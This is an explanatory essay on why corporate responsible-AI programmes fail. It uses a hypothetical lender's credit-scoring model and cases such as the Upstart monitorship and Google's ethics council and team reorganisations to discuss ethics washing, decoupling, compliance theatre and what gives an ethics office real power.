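# Why responsible-AI ethics programmes fail in practice

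## What a responsible-AI programme contains and what counts as failure

A responsible-AI programme is the set of principles, offices, reviews, audits, human checks and monitoring that an organisation says it uses to limit harm from its AI. Banks, hospitals, employers and software companies run such programmes, often under the name of AI ethics or AI governance. The harms depend on what the AI is used for. For example, a hospital's triage tool can miss a sick patient, and a lender's scoring model can refuse people who would have repaid, more often in some groups than in others.

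Most technology companies took up responsible-AI work in about 2018, the year in which *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) begins its review of 161 studies. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief, attributes the field's growth largely to the "techlash", the public anger that followed scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. Companies published principles, hired specialists and released free toolkits for testing models, including Microsoft's Fairlearn, IBM's AIF360 and Google's What-If Tool. They also released standard forms for describing a model (model cards) or its data (datasheets). Deng and colleagues found that practitioners knew little of the toolkits before 2022, but that many have used them in daily work since 2023.

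Standards and law followed. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, published in 2023 by NIST, the US standards institute, is a voluntary guide to four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations can also earn certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI from the same year. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), certification depends on organisational controls such as policies and internal responsibilities. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, makes some steps compulsory for high-risk uses. In June 2026, however, the Council of the EU announced in *Artificial Intelligence* that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

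### One lender, one model

A hypothetical lender makes personal loans and receives 20,000 applications a year. Its data scientists want to build a credit-scoring model, a program that uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the probability that they will default. The lender will refuse anyone whose estimate exceeds a cut-off.

Two years earlier the lender's executives, with help from its lawyers, published a page of principles, including a promise to treat applicants fairly. A promise like this gives staff a common limit, so a team chasing loan volume cannot claim ignorance, and objectors can cite it. But it does not tell a data scientist how large a gap in approval rates is too large. More than 100 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed report similar complaints that guidance is too abstract to apply to daily work.

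Before building anything, the data scientists take their proposal to the ethics board, an internal group with members from the legal, risk and product departments and perhaps an outside academic. The board's job is to stop uses that should not go ahead in any form and to set conditions on others where needed. In this case, it approves the project but forbids the data scientists to include the name of the applicant's university in the model's inputs.

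A product manager and a compliance officer then write an impact assessment, recording whom the model could harm, how badly, and what the lender will do about it. The assessment guards against harm that nobody thought to look for. Here they notice that recent immigrants have short credit histories and may score badly for that reason alone. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires private lenders to assess the effects of credit scoring on fundamental rights before they first use it. The EU has postponed the deadline for uses including credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

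The next component is a fairness audit, which measures whether the model's outcomes or errors differ between groups of people. The lender's own data scientists or an outside firm runs it on past applications. It is meant to catch gaps that no single decision would reveal. Suppose the model approves 68% of applicants born in the country and 51% of those born abroad. The impact ratio, a group's approval rate divided by the highest group's rate, is 51/68, or 0.75. An old rule of thumb from US employment regulators treats a ratio under 0.80 as a warning. The independent monitors of Upstart, an AI lender, used a stricter threshold of 0.90 (Relman Colfax, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*, 2024). A ratio under the threshold does not prove unlawful discrimination, but under the monitors' method it obliges the lender to look for another model that does the same job with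 a smaller gap.

American lenders have less federal reason to run this audit than they had a year ago. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) decided to stop using disparate impact (discrimination shown by unequal results, without proof of intent) under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July. It remains unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading of the Act, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

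Once the model is running, a credit officer reviews each refusal before the letter goes out. The officer sees the application, the score and the main reasons for it, and may reverse the decision. This review is the lender's form of human oversight, which the EU AI Act also requires for high-risk systems. It is meant to catch mistakes about individuals that don't show up in averages, such as a credit file that mixes up two people with the same name.

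Monitoring continues as long as the model is in use. Every month the lender's risk analysts compare predicted defaults with actual ones, and approval rates across groups. They look for drift, a change in the applicants, the data, the model or its use that makes the pre-launch tests unreliable. Upstart once had to follow a similar plan under an arrangement with the CFPB. It had to notify the Bureau before significantly changing its model, report on how its customers and the model's performance were changing, and test periodically for adverse impact and for accuracy by group.

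Large US banks divide this labour more formally. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, distinguishes model developers from validators and leaves internal auditors to judge whether the whole arrangement works. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise, independence and standing to get something changed. The guidance is not binding and does not cover generative AI.

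*Responsible AI* (2026) divides a programme into structures, such as boards and ethics officers, and procedures, such as assessments and audits. It proposes that their strengths multiply rather than add, so that weakness in one limits the whole programme. This is not a measured result, but the lender's case makes it plausible, because an audit that finds a ratio of 0.75 achieves little if nobody has the power to hold back the launch.

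### When a programme fails

A responsible-AI programme fails when the risk of harm is no lower than it would have been without the programme. Risk is used here in NIST's sense, a combination of how probable an event is and how serious its consequences are.

Suppose that without any programme the lender would wrongly refuse 600 people a year who would have repaid. If it still wrongly refuses 600 similar people with the programme in place, the programme has failed, however hard its staff worked. If it wrongly refuses 450, the programme has cut that harm by a quarter. Those 450 people still have a grievance, but their refusals do not prove that the programme failed. A year without complaints does not prove that it works either, because refused applicants may not know they have grounds to complain.

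A lender's responsible-AI programme should be compared with the same lender's ordinary commercial controls, because the lender would check a scoring model anyway to avoid losing money. The Federal Reserve's guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and corrections made to avoid those consequences would have happened without an ethics board. The programme should therefore be judged on what it changes where the lender's and applicant's interests differ. For example, refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it harms the applicant but doesn't appear in the lender's losses.

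This is a low bar, because a programme that lowers the risk slightly at enormous cost still passes. The definition also counts programmes that make matters worse as failures. For example, a clean audit could persuade the lender's executives to extend the model from small loans to mortgages.

Failure can come about in three ways, and the simplest is that nobody carries out the step. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims in Massachusetts. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), from the state Attorney General's Office, lists among the allegations that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. The office also alleged that one input, the average default rate at an applicant's school, penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more than white ones, which is the kind of effect such a test is meant to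 find. These remain allegations. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, which draws on audit experience but gives no counts, calls missing process the main cause of real incidents, with systems discriminating because no one was required to check them for fairness before launch. A written requirement may not be enough. Deng and colleagues found that organisations in finance, human resources and healthcare often made fairness testing a formal requirement but then rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

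A company can also carry out the step and then make the same decision it would have made without it. The Upstart monitorship shows how this might happen without bad faith. Relman Colfax, the law firm that led it, found lower approval rates for Black applicants and identified an alternative model that would probably have narrowed the gap. Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitors recommended a rule for future updates instead of a particular replacement. They and Upstart disagreed over how much less accurate a fairer model could be. The monitors proposed accepting an alternative if its accuracy score fell within the uncertainty range around the existing model's score. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly, along with the uncertainty in that difference. It argued that its funders are highly sensitive to accuracy, and it declined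 the rule.

The choice matters because developers have tuned the existing model for accuracy, so fairer alternatives usually score a little lower. A company that insists on equal accuracy can search diligently for a fairer model at every update and never adopt one. Relman Colfax warned that even an elaborate testing protocol could then become "window-dressing". That does not show that Upstart's programme was empty. The company adopted nearly all the other recommendations and says its own approach can reduce disparities substantially, though the monitors did not verify this claim. The monitors also conceded that a court might side with Upstart. Ethics washing, which means signalling a commitment without sufficiently acting on it, can also leave decisions unchanged, but Upstart and the monitors disagreed openly over a technical question.

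Some programmes change decisions, but not the ones that cause the harm. Suppose the invented lender adjusts its model after the audit and the impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.92. Its marketing department still sends offers only to people whom another piece of software predicts will qualify, and few of those people were born abroad. The audit covers only applicants, so it misses people who never applied because they never received an offer. Relman Colfax cautioned lenders not to take comfort from a clean underwriting test when earlier steps have already screened people out.

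The available tools and measures make this kind of failure more likely. Deng and colleagues report that existing tools focus on a model's outputs and give little support at earlier stages, such as labelling the data or choosing what to predict. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a study of the measures used in AI ethics, found that these measures focus on a few principles and a limited set of familiar hazards.

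### Counting activity and measuring results

Process measures, which record activity, are the easiest figures to collect about a programme. The lender might report twelve policies in force, 94% of staff trained, and 40 out of 40 reviews complete. Such figures can show only that a step was missed. The annual report would list the same 40 completed reviews whether they changed nothing or spared hundreds of people a wrongful refusal.

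The official frameworks have not solved the problem of measuring outcomes. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) leaves ways of measuring "bottom-line improvements" to future work, and most of the expected benefits it lists are processes, policies or greater awareness. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which compares countries, is meant to assess whether governance arrangements work in practice as well as whether they exist, but a complaints office can work well without reducing the number of wrongs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) separates measures of whether a mechanism is present and working from measures of the outcomes an organisation wants. This distinction is useful, but its list of programme measures puts completed conformity assessments, with a target of 100%, alongside incident rates. A compliance department can meet that target without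 improving outcomes for applicants.

An outcome measure records what happened to the people affected and compares it with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. For the lender, that could be the number of creditworthy people refused in each group, or the interest charged to people of equal risk. A lender made this kind of comparison under an earlier arrangement with the CFPB. It spent 22 months comparing its machine-learning model with a traditional one, looking at who got credit, at what price, and whether its model produced larger gaps by race, ethnicity, sex or age.

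That design isolates the effect of the model. To isolate the effect of the programme, the invented lender would have to run the same applications through both the model its data scientists first proposed and the version it released after review. If the two gave different decisions on 900 applications, the lender would need to know which of those applicants would have repaid, but it has no repayment record for anyone it refused. It could approve a small random sample of the people it would otherwise turn down, or find out how they fared with other lenders. Both options cost money, and measuring a rare harm may take years of data. Even with a good measure, the lender would have to decide what level signals harm, and *Measuring What Matters* found no clear criteria for this.

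Leaving the outcome unmeasured also causes problems inside the company. The Stanford HAI brief, based on interviews with 25 practitioners, found that ethics is hard to quantify and therefore easy to push aside where metrics drive a company's goals.

Research on these programmes has a similar gap, in that there is far more evidence about how people in them work than about whether fewer people come to harm. Deng and colleagues gathered 161 studies, of which 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. They selected studies of practitioners, so their count excludes tests of AI systems alone.

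## Ethics washing, decoupling and compliance theatre

Where nobody measures outcomes, an organisation can have a complete responsible-AI programme on paper while the risk stays the same. Three main terms describe this problem. Ethics washing is signalling a commitment without sufficiently acting on it. Decoupling is a gap between formal policy and daily practice, or between a practice and its intended result. Compliance theatre is activity that produces evidence of compliance with a rule without reducing the risk the rule addresses.

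Ethics washing, decoupling and compliance theatre overlap but are not interchangeable. A lender that advertises its fairness but has no fairness policy is ethics washing, but it isn't decoupling because there is no policy for it to ignore. If its staff ignore an internal testing policy that outsiders don't know about, the policy is decoupled, but the lender isn't ethics washing because it has signalled nothing to outsiders. A lender that fills a regulator's required form with stock phrases is engaged in compliance theatre, even if it never publicly claims to be ethical.

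### What makes a claim ethics washing

Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, reviewed scholarly definitions of ethics washing and found that all of them describe an organisation whose intentions or behaviour do not sufficiently match what it signals about ethics. The Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, defines the term by intention, as "feigning ethical consideration" to improve how others see a person or organisation. Applying that definition requires knowing what the executives were thinking.

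Biddle and colleagues choose a definition based on behaviour because they want outsiders to be able to judge a company, and outsiders can observe its conduct but not its motives. They do not claim that definitions based on intention are wrong.

Under the behavioural definition, a company that harms people but advertises no ethical commitments is not ethics washing. The standard is what the company itself has promised. If a lender promises equal treatment, critics only have to show that it does not act on the promise, without settling which theory of fairness is correct. Biddle and colleagues leave aside the question of blame, so on their account a company can be ethics washing even if nobody in it has lied.

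Many disputes will be over the word "sufficiently", since few organisations do everything they promise. Biddle and colleagues set no threshold, but they suggest in a note considering both how far the conduct falls short and how much harm the false impression could do. A company that slightly overstates how often its ethics board meets may only be exaggerating, while one that overstates how strictly it tested a tool for the police may contribute to a false arrest.

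The behavioural definition is also hard to apply, because outsiders can see that a lender has an ethics board but rarely whether the board changed a decision. Biddle and colleagues reply that a company which advertises its ethics takes on a duty to answer questions about it. If the company stays silent or sends back marketing material, that is a reason to suspect ethics washing, though not proof.

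### How policy and practice come apart

The theory of decoupling is much older than AI ethics. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) tried to explain why organisations kept adding formal departments, policies and programmes when research kept finding that daily work did not follow them. They proposed that organisations adopt such structures because society regards them as proper, and not only to coordinate complicated work, as the usual explanation held. Adopting them brings legitimacy, money and protection from criticism, whether or not the structures work. For example, a company needs No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, even if nobody enforces the rule.

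These structures cause problems when managers try to enforce them closely. General rules fit particular cases badly, rules from different sources conflict, and a manager who inspected everything would mostly create a public record of failures. Organisations therefore leave the work to professionals, keep their goals vague and avoid collecting data on results, and everyone assumes that everyone else is doing the job properly. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement.

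Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to decouple policy from practice mainly where outsiders find the output hard to judge. A lender's executives will watch defaults closely, but wrongful refusals do not appear in its accounts, so its practice can differ from its fairness policy without anyone noticing. Meyer and Rowan offered arguments and illustrations rather than new data, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall.

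Lauren Edelman, a scholar of organisations and law, studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act, which banned discrimination without clearly defining it. Her 1992 article identified three features of a law that leave employers to decide what compliance means: vague wording, a focus on procedure and weak enforcement, according to *Organizations and Law* (2024), a guide to her work by the podcast Talking About Organizations. Employers set up new offices and posts, and others were likely to copy whatever survived a legal challenge. This is symbolic compliance, in which visible structures stand for obedience to the law whether or not they reduce discrimination. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman also pointed to the lack of clear outcome measures and argued that employers' ideas of compliance had shaped those of the courts. Some AI rules share these features. New York City's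 law on hiring tools, for instance, requires employers to publish a bias audit but sets no minimum score.

Most research on decoupling had concerned policy-practice decoupling, in which staff do not follow a policy. For example, a lender might require a fairness test that nobody runs. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argued that means-ends decoupling, in which staff follow a policy that does not achieve its purpose, had become more common and more serious. The lender's data scientists might run the test exactly as the policy says, yet applicants fare no better. They concluded that means-ends decoupling makes organisations more complicated, keeps them in constant reform and often diverts resources from their main goals.

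*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), the full study behind the Stanford HAI brief, calls AI ethics a good candidate for means-ends decoupling. Demands for transparency have made it shameful for a company to ignore its own policies, so staff are more likely to carry them out, but the results of those policies are hard to measure.

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* that independent audits often leave both gaps open, because auditors tend to verify an organisation's system of controls instead of the activity itself. Checking every loan would take too long, so an auditor checks that the lender has a procedure for reviewing loans, that somebody is responsible for it and that the records are complete. The auditor can truthfully report that these controls are in order while the model continues to reject applicants it should accept. Certification under ISO/IEC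 42001 depends on such controls, so it is open to the same objection. The objection applies less to fairness audits, which measure the model's own decisions. Power (2000), in *The audit society – second thoughts*, conceded that many of the book's claims needed more empirical support, and that research had yet to show that the growth of auditing was more than a British phenomenon.

### The theatre argument

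These ideas suggest an argument about incentives:

1. Outsiders such as customers, investors and regulators reward visible commitment to ethics.
2. They cannot observe whether the commitment has any effect.
3. Changing products and decisions costs time and money.
4. Organisations therefore tend to supply the visible part and neglect the rest.

This can happen without anyone being dishonest if the visible work keeps its budget from year to year and the less visible work does not.

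Some evidence suggests that visible commitment benefits organisations. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations with the approved structures to get loans more easily. *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (2026), a study of Chinese companies, cites recent large-sample research with a similar finding, that companies with largely symbolic AI disclosures got bank loans more easily. Those companies were exaggerating their technology rather than their ethics, so the finding is only an analogy. Visible commitment can also backfire, as it did in 2019 when Google dissolved a new AI advisory council after nine days of criticism.

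Some outsiders can observe the effects. Relman Colfax found the gap in Upstart's approval rates because it had access to the company's data and the skill to analyse them, but most customers and investors lack both. Other outsiders could look but prefer not to. Meyer and Rowan noted that accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies often accept an organisation's credentials at face value because this is more stable than inspecting. *Symbolic pressures and the subtle dynamics of the institutional game* argues further that policymakers often promote a practice while silently expecting organisations to adopt it only for show. Where that is true, publishing more data about AI systems will achieve little, because those with the power to act on it do not want it.

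Substantive ethics work has drawbacks for a company, and delay is a major one. The ethics workers interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* described companies built around product launches, where changes that might delay a launch were at risk of not being made. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, argues that competition makes this worse. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean that oversight formally exists but loses its influence on decisions, for example because faster development leaves no time for review. Unlike ethics washing, which concerns a company's public image, ethics suppression concerns its internal decisions. Frimpong compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using governance documents, public statements and reports of disputes. These sources can show that an ethics team lost authority, but they cannot easily show that competition was the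 reason.

The visible part of an ethics programme, such as committees, forms and certificates, also takes up staff time, and Bromley and Powell's prediction of growing complexity implies that it will take up more. A company that only wanted to save money would do less of this visible work as well as less of the substantive work.

Outside pressure tends to produce compliance theatre, but not in every company. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, studied large American companies in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when outsiders wanted proof that boards controlled their managers. Some companies announced plans to buy back their own shares and carried them out, while others announced plans that remained largely symbolic. Money spent on buybacks is far easier to count than the harm an ethics programme prevents, yet some companies still did not follow through. This suggests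 that better measurement alone will not end compliance theatre.

The theatre argument also fits poorly when a company spends heavily on tests that do not work. Because its executives are no better than outsiders at telling whether the tests work, they have not chosen appearance over substance.

### Three lenders with the same paperwork

Suppose three lenders, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have identical paperwork. Each publicly claims to test every lending model for fairness before launch. Each has an ethics board, a testing policy and a completed form for each of its 30 models. At all three, some models charge applicants born abroad more interest than their risk justifies, and their ethics programmes have not changed this.

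Alder's executives set up the programme to calm investors after a critical newspaper story. Its staff fill in the forms after launch, copying the figures from an older model. Birch's executives mean what they publish, but they have hired only one analyst. She or he tests four models properly and completes the forms for the other 26 from the developers' descriptions. Cedar employs eight analysts, who test every model before launch and can block any that fails. Their test compares approval rates but not interest rates, so every model has passed.

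Checking which documents exist would not distinguish the three lenders. None of them fits the example of ethics washing in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026), which is a company that publishes an AI ethics pledge with "no policy, board, or audits".

Alder is guilty of ethics washing whether the term is defined by intention or by behaviour, but Birch is guilty only if it is defined by behaviour. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, uses the term for cases where ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint", which describes Alder. Birch says that it tests every model but tests only four out of 30, in a business where mistakes can cost borrowers a great deal. Biddle and colleagues similarly conclude that an organisation with a sincere and powerful ethics office could still be ethics washing if the office is too small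 for the organisation. The charge is against Birch's claim, which misleads borrowers as much as Alder's does, and not against its analyst.

Cedar does what it says, so it is not ethics washing. It would be closer to ethics washing if it advertised "fair loans for everyone". It would cross the line if an analyst then pointed out the problem with interest rates and the executives kept the slogan without changing the test.

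The decoupling is between policy and practice at Alder and Birch, and between means and ends at Cedar. If a regulator requires the forms, all three lenders are engaged in compliance theatre, because the term depends on what happens to the risk, not on anyone's motives.

The three companies need different remedies, even though their paperwork is similar. Extra money would not help Alder, because its executives would spend it on marketing. Alder needs an outsider with the power to inspect its models and penalise false claims. Birch needs more analysts. The threat of a penalty might persuade its executives to hire them, but they could instead narrow their claim to "we test our four largest models", which would end the ethics washing without helping borrowers. Cedar needs a different test, because more staff or stricter enforcement of its present policy would only produce more of the wrong measurements.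 It will discover that its test is wrong only by comparing what borrowers of equal risk pay.

A regulator that cannot tell which kind of lender it is dealing with may check only that each one runs the test in its policy. If this works, Alder and Birch will become like Cedar, with accurate paperwork but loans that are still overpriced. This is still progress, because a company that runs its tests might notice that they are the wrong ones.

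### Good faith, and symbols that gain force

Like Birch and Cedar, real companies can fail without bad faith. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. They found that companies under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the company, the response was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned. Meyer and Rowan described the confidence that holds decoupled organisations together as "in no way fraudulent". The writer Robin Berjon uses "ethicswishing" for a well-meant failure in which people in technology trust that good intentions and technical understanding are enough preparation.

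For this reason, an accusation of bad faith is often a poor way for a critic to start. Birch's executives could truthfully deny the accusation and change nothing, but they would find it harder to explain why one analyst is responsible for 30 models.

A structure that begins as a symbol can also gain influence, because the people hired to run it may take it seriously. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* describes ethics workers who try to bring policy, practice and results back together instead of serving as "ceremonial props". They rely mostly on persuasion, because they lack authority. If Alder hired someone like this, that person could at least quote Alder's published claim in an argument with a product manager.

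Pressure can also come from outside the company. Biddle and colleagues suggest that persistent questions from journalists and researchers can make an ethics office more useful to its company, and so more powerful. Courts can apply stronger pressure, but do not always do so. In 1999 Edelman and two co-authors studied the grievance procedures that American employers had set up partly to shield themselves from liability, however well the procedures reduced discrimination. According to Talking About Organizations, courts might treat such a procedure as evidence of reasonable effort, or disregard it and hold the employer liable. Courts give an employer a reason to make its procedure work when they examine what it achieves, but if they are satisfied that it exists, other employers have a reason to copy it as it is.

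Some critics dismiss the whole field. Tafani's *What's Wrong with AI Ethics Narratives* describes work on algorithmic fairness and value alignment as a distraction that helps technology companies avoid regulation. The blog post *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) argues that companies typically refuse any change that would slow development or reduce profits, and hire ethicists to rubber-stamp projects.

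Bietti (2020), a legal scholar, agrees in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* that ethics washing by technology companies is on the rise, but argues that critics have responded by trivialising ethics, which Bietti calls "ethics bashing". In Bietti's view, these critics equate ethics with company boards and self-regulation, and treat moral philosophy as a cover for bad behaviour, a rival to political organising, or academic talk removed from practice. Bietti sees moral philosophy as a way of evaluating competing policies, including the policy of leaving companies to regulate themselves. For example, a critic who condemns Alder for misleading its borrowers is already making a moral argument.

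*AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* (van Maanen, 2022) describes a debate in which some academics want to replace ethics with other tools, while others warn against turning a criticism of ethics washing into a criticism of ethics itself. This warning is a better defence of moral philosophy than of corporate programmes, since someone can agree with it and still doubt that a particular ethics board reduces any harm.

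A critic who treated all three lenders as frauds would close Birch's office, which needs staff, and Cedar's, which needs a better test. Compliance theatre could also become more common if outsiders assume that every programme is a sham, because a company that pays for a real one then gains no reputational benefit.

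## What gives an ethics board or office real power

Companies like to advertise their ethics offices, but outsiders can reward a working programme only if they can tell it from a sham. An ethics office is a unit or board, internal or external, whose job is to align an organisation's AI work with stated values. Examples include Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and Salesforce's Office of Ethical and Humane Use. Biddle and colleagues call an office symbolic if the organisation advertises it as promoting ethical values but it does not promote them. The members of a symbolic office may still be thoughtful people who give good advice.

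Biddle and colleagues argue that what separates a real ethics office from a symbolic one is power, meaning the ability to get others to do something they would not otherwise do. For example, the office has exercised power if a data scientist drops an input from a credit model only because the office objected.

### Power through dependence

The theory behind this account dates from 1971, when Hickson and four co-authors proposed that some departments gain power over others in the same organisation because the others depend on them. In a factory, the only mechanics who can repair the machines may have more influence than their rank suggests, because production stops without them. A department has power if it meets three conditions, and the more fully it meets them, the more power it has.

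To have real power, an ethics board or office must handle uncertainty that matters to other units. A lender's product managers, for example, do not know how regulators, journalists or applicants will react to a new credit model. An ethics office that can predict the reaction and get the model changed in time reduces their risk of a bad one.

The office must also be hard to replace. Biddle and colleagues think an effective office needs people who know ethics, understand AI well enough to spot the technical choices that matter, and can get on with engineers who are in a hurry. The office would have little power over the lender if any consultancy could sell the same help.

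Finally, the office must be central, meaning that its work connects with that of other units and that the organisation's main business would quickly suffer if the office stopped. An office might become central by checking products before release, placing ethicists in development teams, or training every employee.

An organisation rarely depends on its ethics office unless someone is pressuring the organisation. Biddle and colleagues describe pressure from customers and campaigners, from governments, and from powerful individuals such as investors or employees who are hard to replace. They consider all three kinds difficult to sustain. Campaigners run short of money, the public cannot see what companies are doing, and well-intentioned executives also have financial interests.

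An office can lose power without any change inside the company. After the CFPB gave up disparate impact, for example, American lenders had less need for people who can test for it. An office that relied on that need now has a weaker case in disputes with product teams.

### Questions for a company

Biddle and colleagues turn the theory into questions that a journalist, auditor or regulator could put to a company. Some are about whether the office is genuine: which values does it promote, does it turn them into specific requirements for developers, and can staff report problems in confidence? Others are about its power: do projects need its approval, can it refuse, has it ever done so, and do other units obey its decisions? Good answers to both sets are a reason to think that the office is more than a symbol.

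The remaining questions cover the office's capacity and who oversees it, including its budget, its size relative to the development teams, and who can dismiss its members. They are meant to identify offices that have power but still fail. A selectively committed office, for example, enforces its rules until a deadline approaches, then lets products launch without review. A co-opted office might ensure that research subjects give informed consent while helping to cover up misconduct elsewhere in the company.

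Some of these questions are much harder to answer with promotional material than others. A company can produce its ethics office's charter to show that the office may refuse a project, but to show that the office has refused one, it has to name the project and explain what happened next. Biddle and colleagues derived the questions from their own concepts and from corporate auditing practice, and they do not present them as a research instrument. It is not known whether companies with good answers cause less harm.

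### Can a powerful office lose every dispute?

According to Biddle and colleagues, an office that meets all three conditions to any degree has some power, and an ethics office with power is at least partly effective.

An ethics office can seem to meet all three conditions and still lose every dispute. Suppose the invented lender's ethics office writes the impact assessment that a regulator requires before any model can launch. Nobody else in the company can write it, and the regulator's reaction is uncertain. But the office's director reports to the head of lending, and whenever the office objects to a model, the head of lending tells it to finish the assessment.

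The lender needs this office, but the office cannot turn that need into influence because its staff are not allowed to withhold their work. The factory mechanics can at least delay a repair. The equivalent for an ethics office is a right to refuse or delay approval, which none of the three conditions guarantees.

Biddle and colleagues could reply that this office does not really cope with uncertainty, because it has no influence on which models the lender builds or releases. That reply would save the theory, but outsiders could no longer use its conditions to find out whether an office influences decisions, because they would need to know that already to judge whether the office meets the conditions.

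Lost disputes are a poor measure of an ethics office's influence. A product manager who expects an argument may remove the worst features before the office sees the model, leaving only the disputes the manager is determined to win. An office could lose ten disputes in a year when managers improved 20 other models because they expected it to object. Similarly, an office that wins every dispute may be raising only objections that nobody minds. But managers will not make changes in advance for an office they know will lose, so it has to win sometimes, or at least be able to cause a delay.

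The conditions may not be necessary either. Biddle and colleagues consider an office that only puts up flyers about social responsibility. They accept that a flyer might lead a researcher to think about an otherwise overlooked harm, but they still classify the office as performative. This fits badly with their definition of power, because the flyer would have led the researcher to do something they would not otherwise have done.

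Their evidence that many real offices lack centrality raises a similar problem. They point out that technology companies have closed ethics offices without apparent disruption to the rest of the business. The closures are good evidence that the business did not depend on these offices, but they don't show that the offices did nothing. A lender could close an office that had protected 150 people a year from wrongful refusal, and its work would carry on as before, perhaps faster, because those people were never part of its workflow.

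The three conditions are therefore more useful for explaining why an office is strong or weak than for proving which it is. Direct evidence that the office has changed decisions is better proof of its power, where outsiders can get it.

### Google's council of 2019

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 to consider the hardest questions under the company's AI principles, such as facial recognition. Its members were unpaid, came from outside the company and would meet four times a year. Google's development teams were free to ignore their recommendations, and a team that ran into a problem just after one meeting would have had to wait about three months for advice.

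Biddle and colleagues use Google's council as their main example of a symbolic office. It does badly on centrality because Google could have abolished it without interrupting any project. Google dissolved the council after nine days, so this is a prediction about what it would have done, but it is hard to see how such a body could have delayed a launch.

Google's council ended because people inside and outside the company objected to the members Google had chosen. Public anger and employee discontent are supposed to give an ethics office power, but they do so only if the company thinks that listening to the office will satisfy the critics. Here the critics objected to the council itself. If they had helped to choose its members, Google might have found the council harder to ignore or dissolve.

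### Google's reorganisations, 2024 to 2026

Google has also moved its internal responsibility teams around the company, which offers a rough natural test of whether an office's position matters.

In 2023 Google's main internal reviewer was a small team called Responsible Innovation, or RESIN, which checked projects against the company's AI principles. It belonged to the compliance office within global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. According to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a summary of a news report from early 2024, RESIN carried out more than 500 reviews in a year, or about two every working day, including one of the chatbot Bard. Its founder then stopped leading the team, and Google began to restructure it, saying the work would continue in a stronger form.

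The figure of 500 projects suggests that RESIN's work reached many parts of Google, which is one half of centrality, but it doesn't show how many of those projects changed. A small team working that fast must either have handled many simple cases or reviewed difficult ones quickly.

In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google's research division would join Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops the company's main models, to be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently joined the central Trust and Safety department, where Google was investing more in testing. Pichai expected the changes to make responsibilities clearer and improve the flow of information between the people working on models and those working on products. He also presented the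 whole reorganisation as a way to simplify decisions and work faster.

Two years later Google decided to move a responsibility team the other way. About 90 people were to leave DeepMind for global affairs in early September 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied chatbots' psychological effects on users. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, some members feared that their research would become less independent and that they would see less of what the developers of Gemini, Google's main AI model, were doing. Without that access, they might not know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google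 refused.

Google denied that its safety work would suffer, saying that many of its teams work on safety and responsibility and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on models and products. This argument is reasonable but incomplete. A larger combined group can share methods and may have a more senior person to speak for it. In the theory's terms, it could become harder to replace but also less central.

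One reason Google gave for the 2024 move was to bring the teams close to the people building models, and one reason it gave for the 2026 move was to bring them close to each other.

The reorganisations are a limited test of the theory. A proper test would count how many models or launches the teams changed in each position. The reported fears date from before the 2026 move, so they are forecasts by people who knew the work well but also had careers and research interests to protect. Much else changed at the same time. Demis Hassabis had just stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive, and three engineers told Fortune (2026) that the laboratory was losing some of its independence as Google gradually absorbed it. If the responsibility team now finds fewer problems, its new position will be only one possible explanation.

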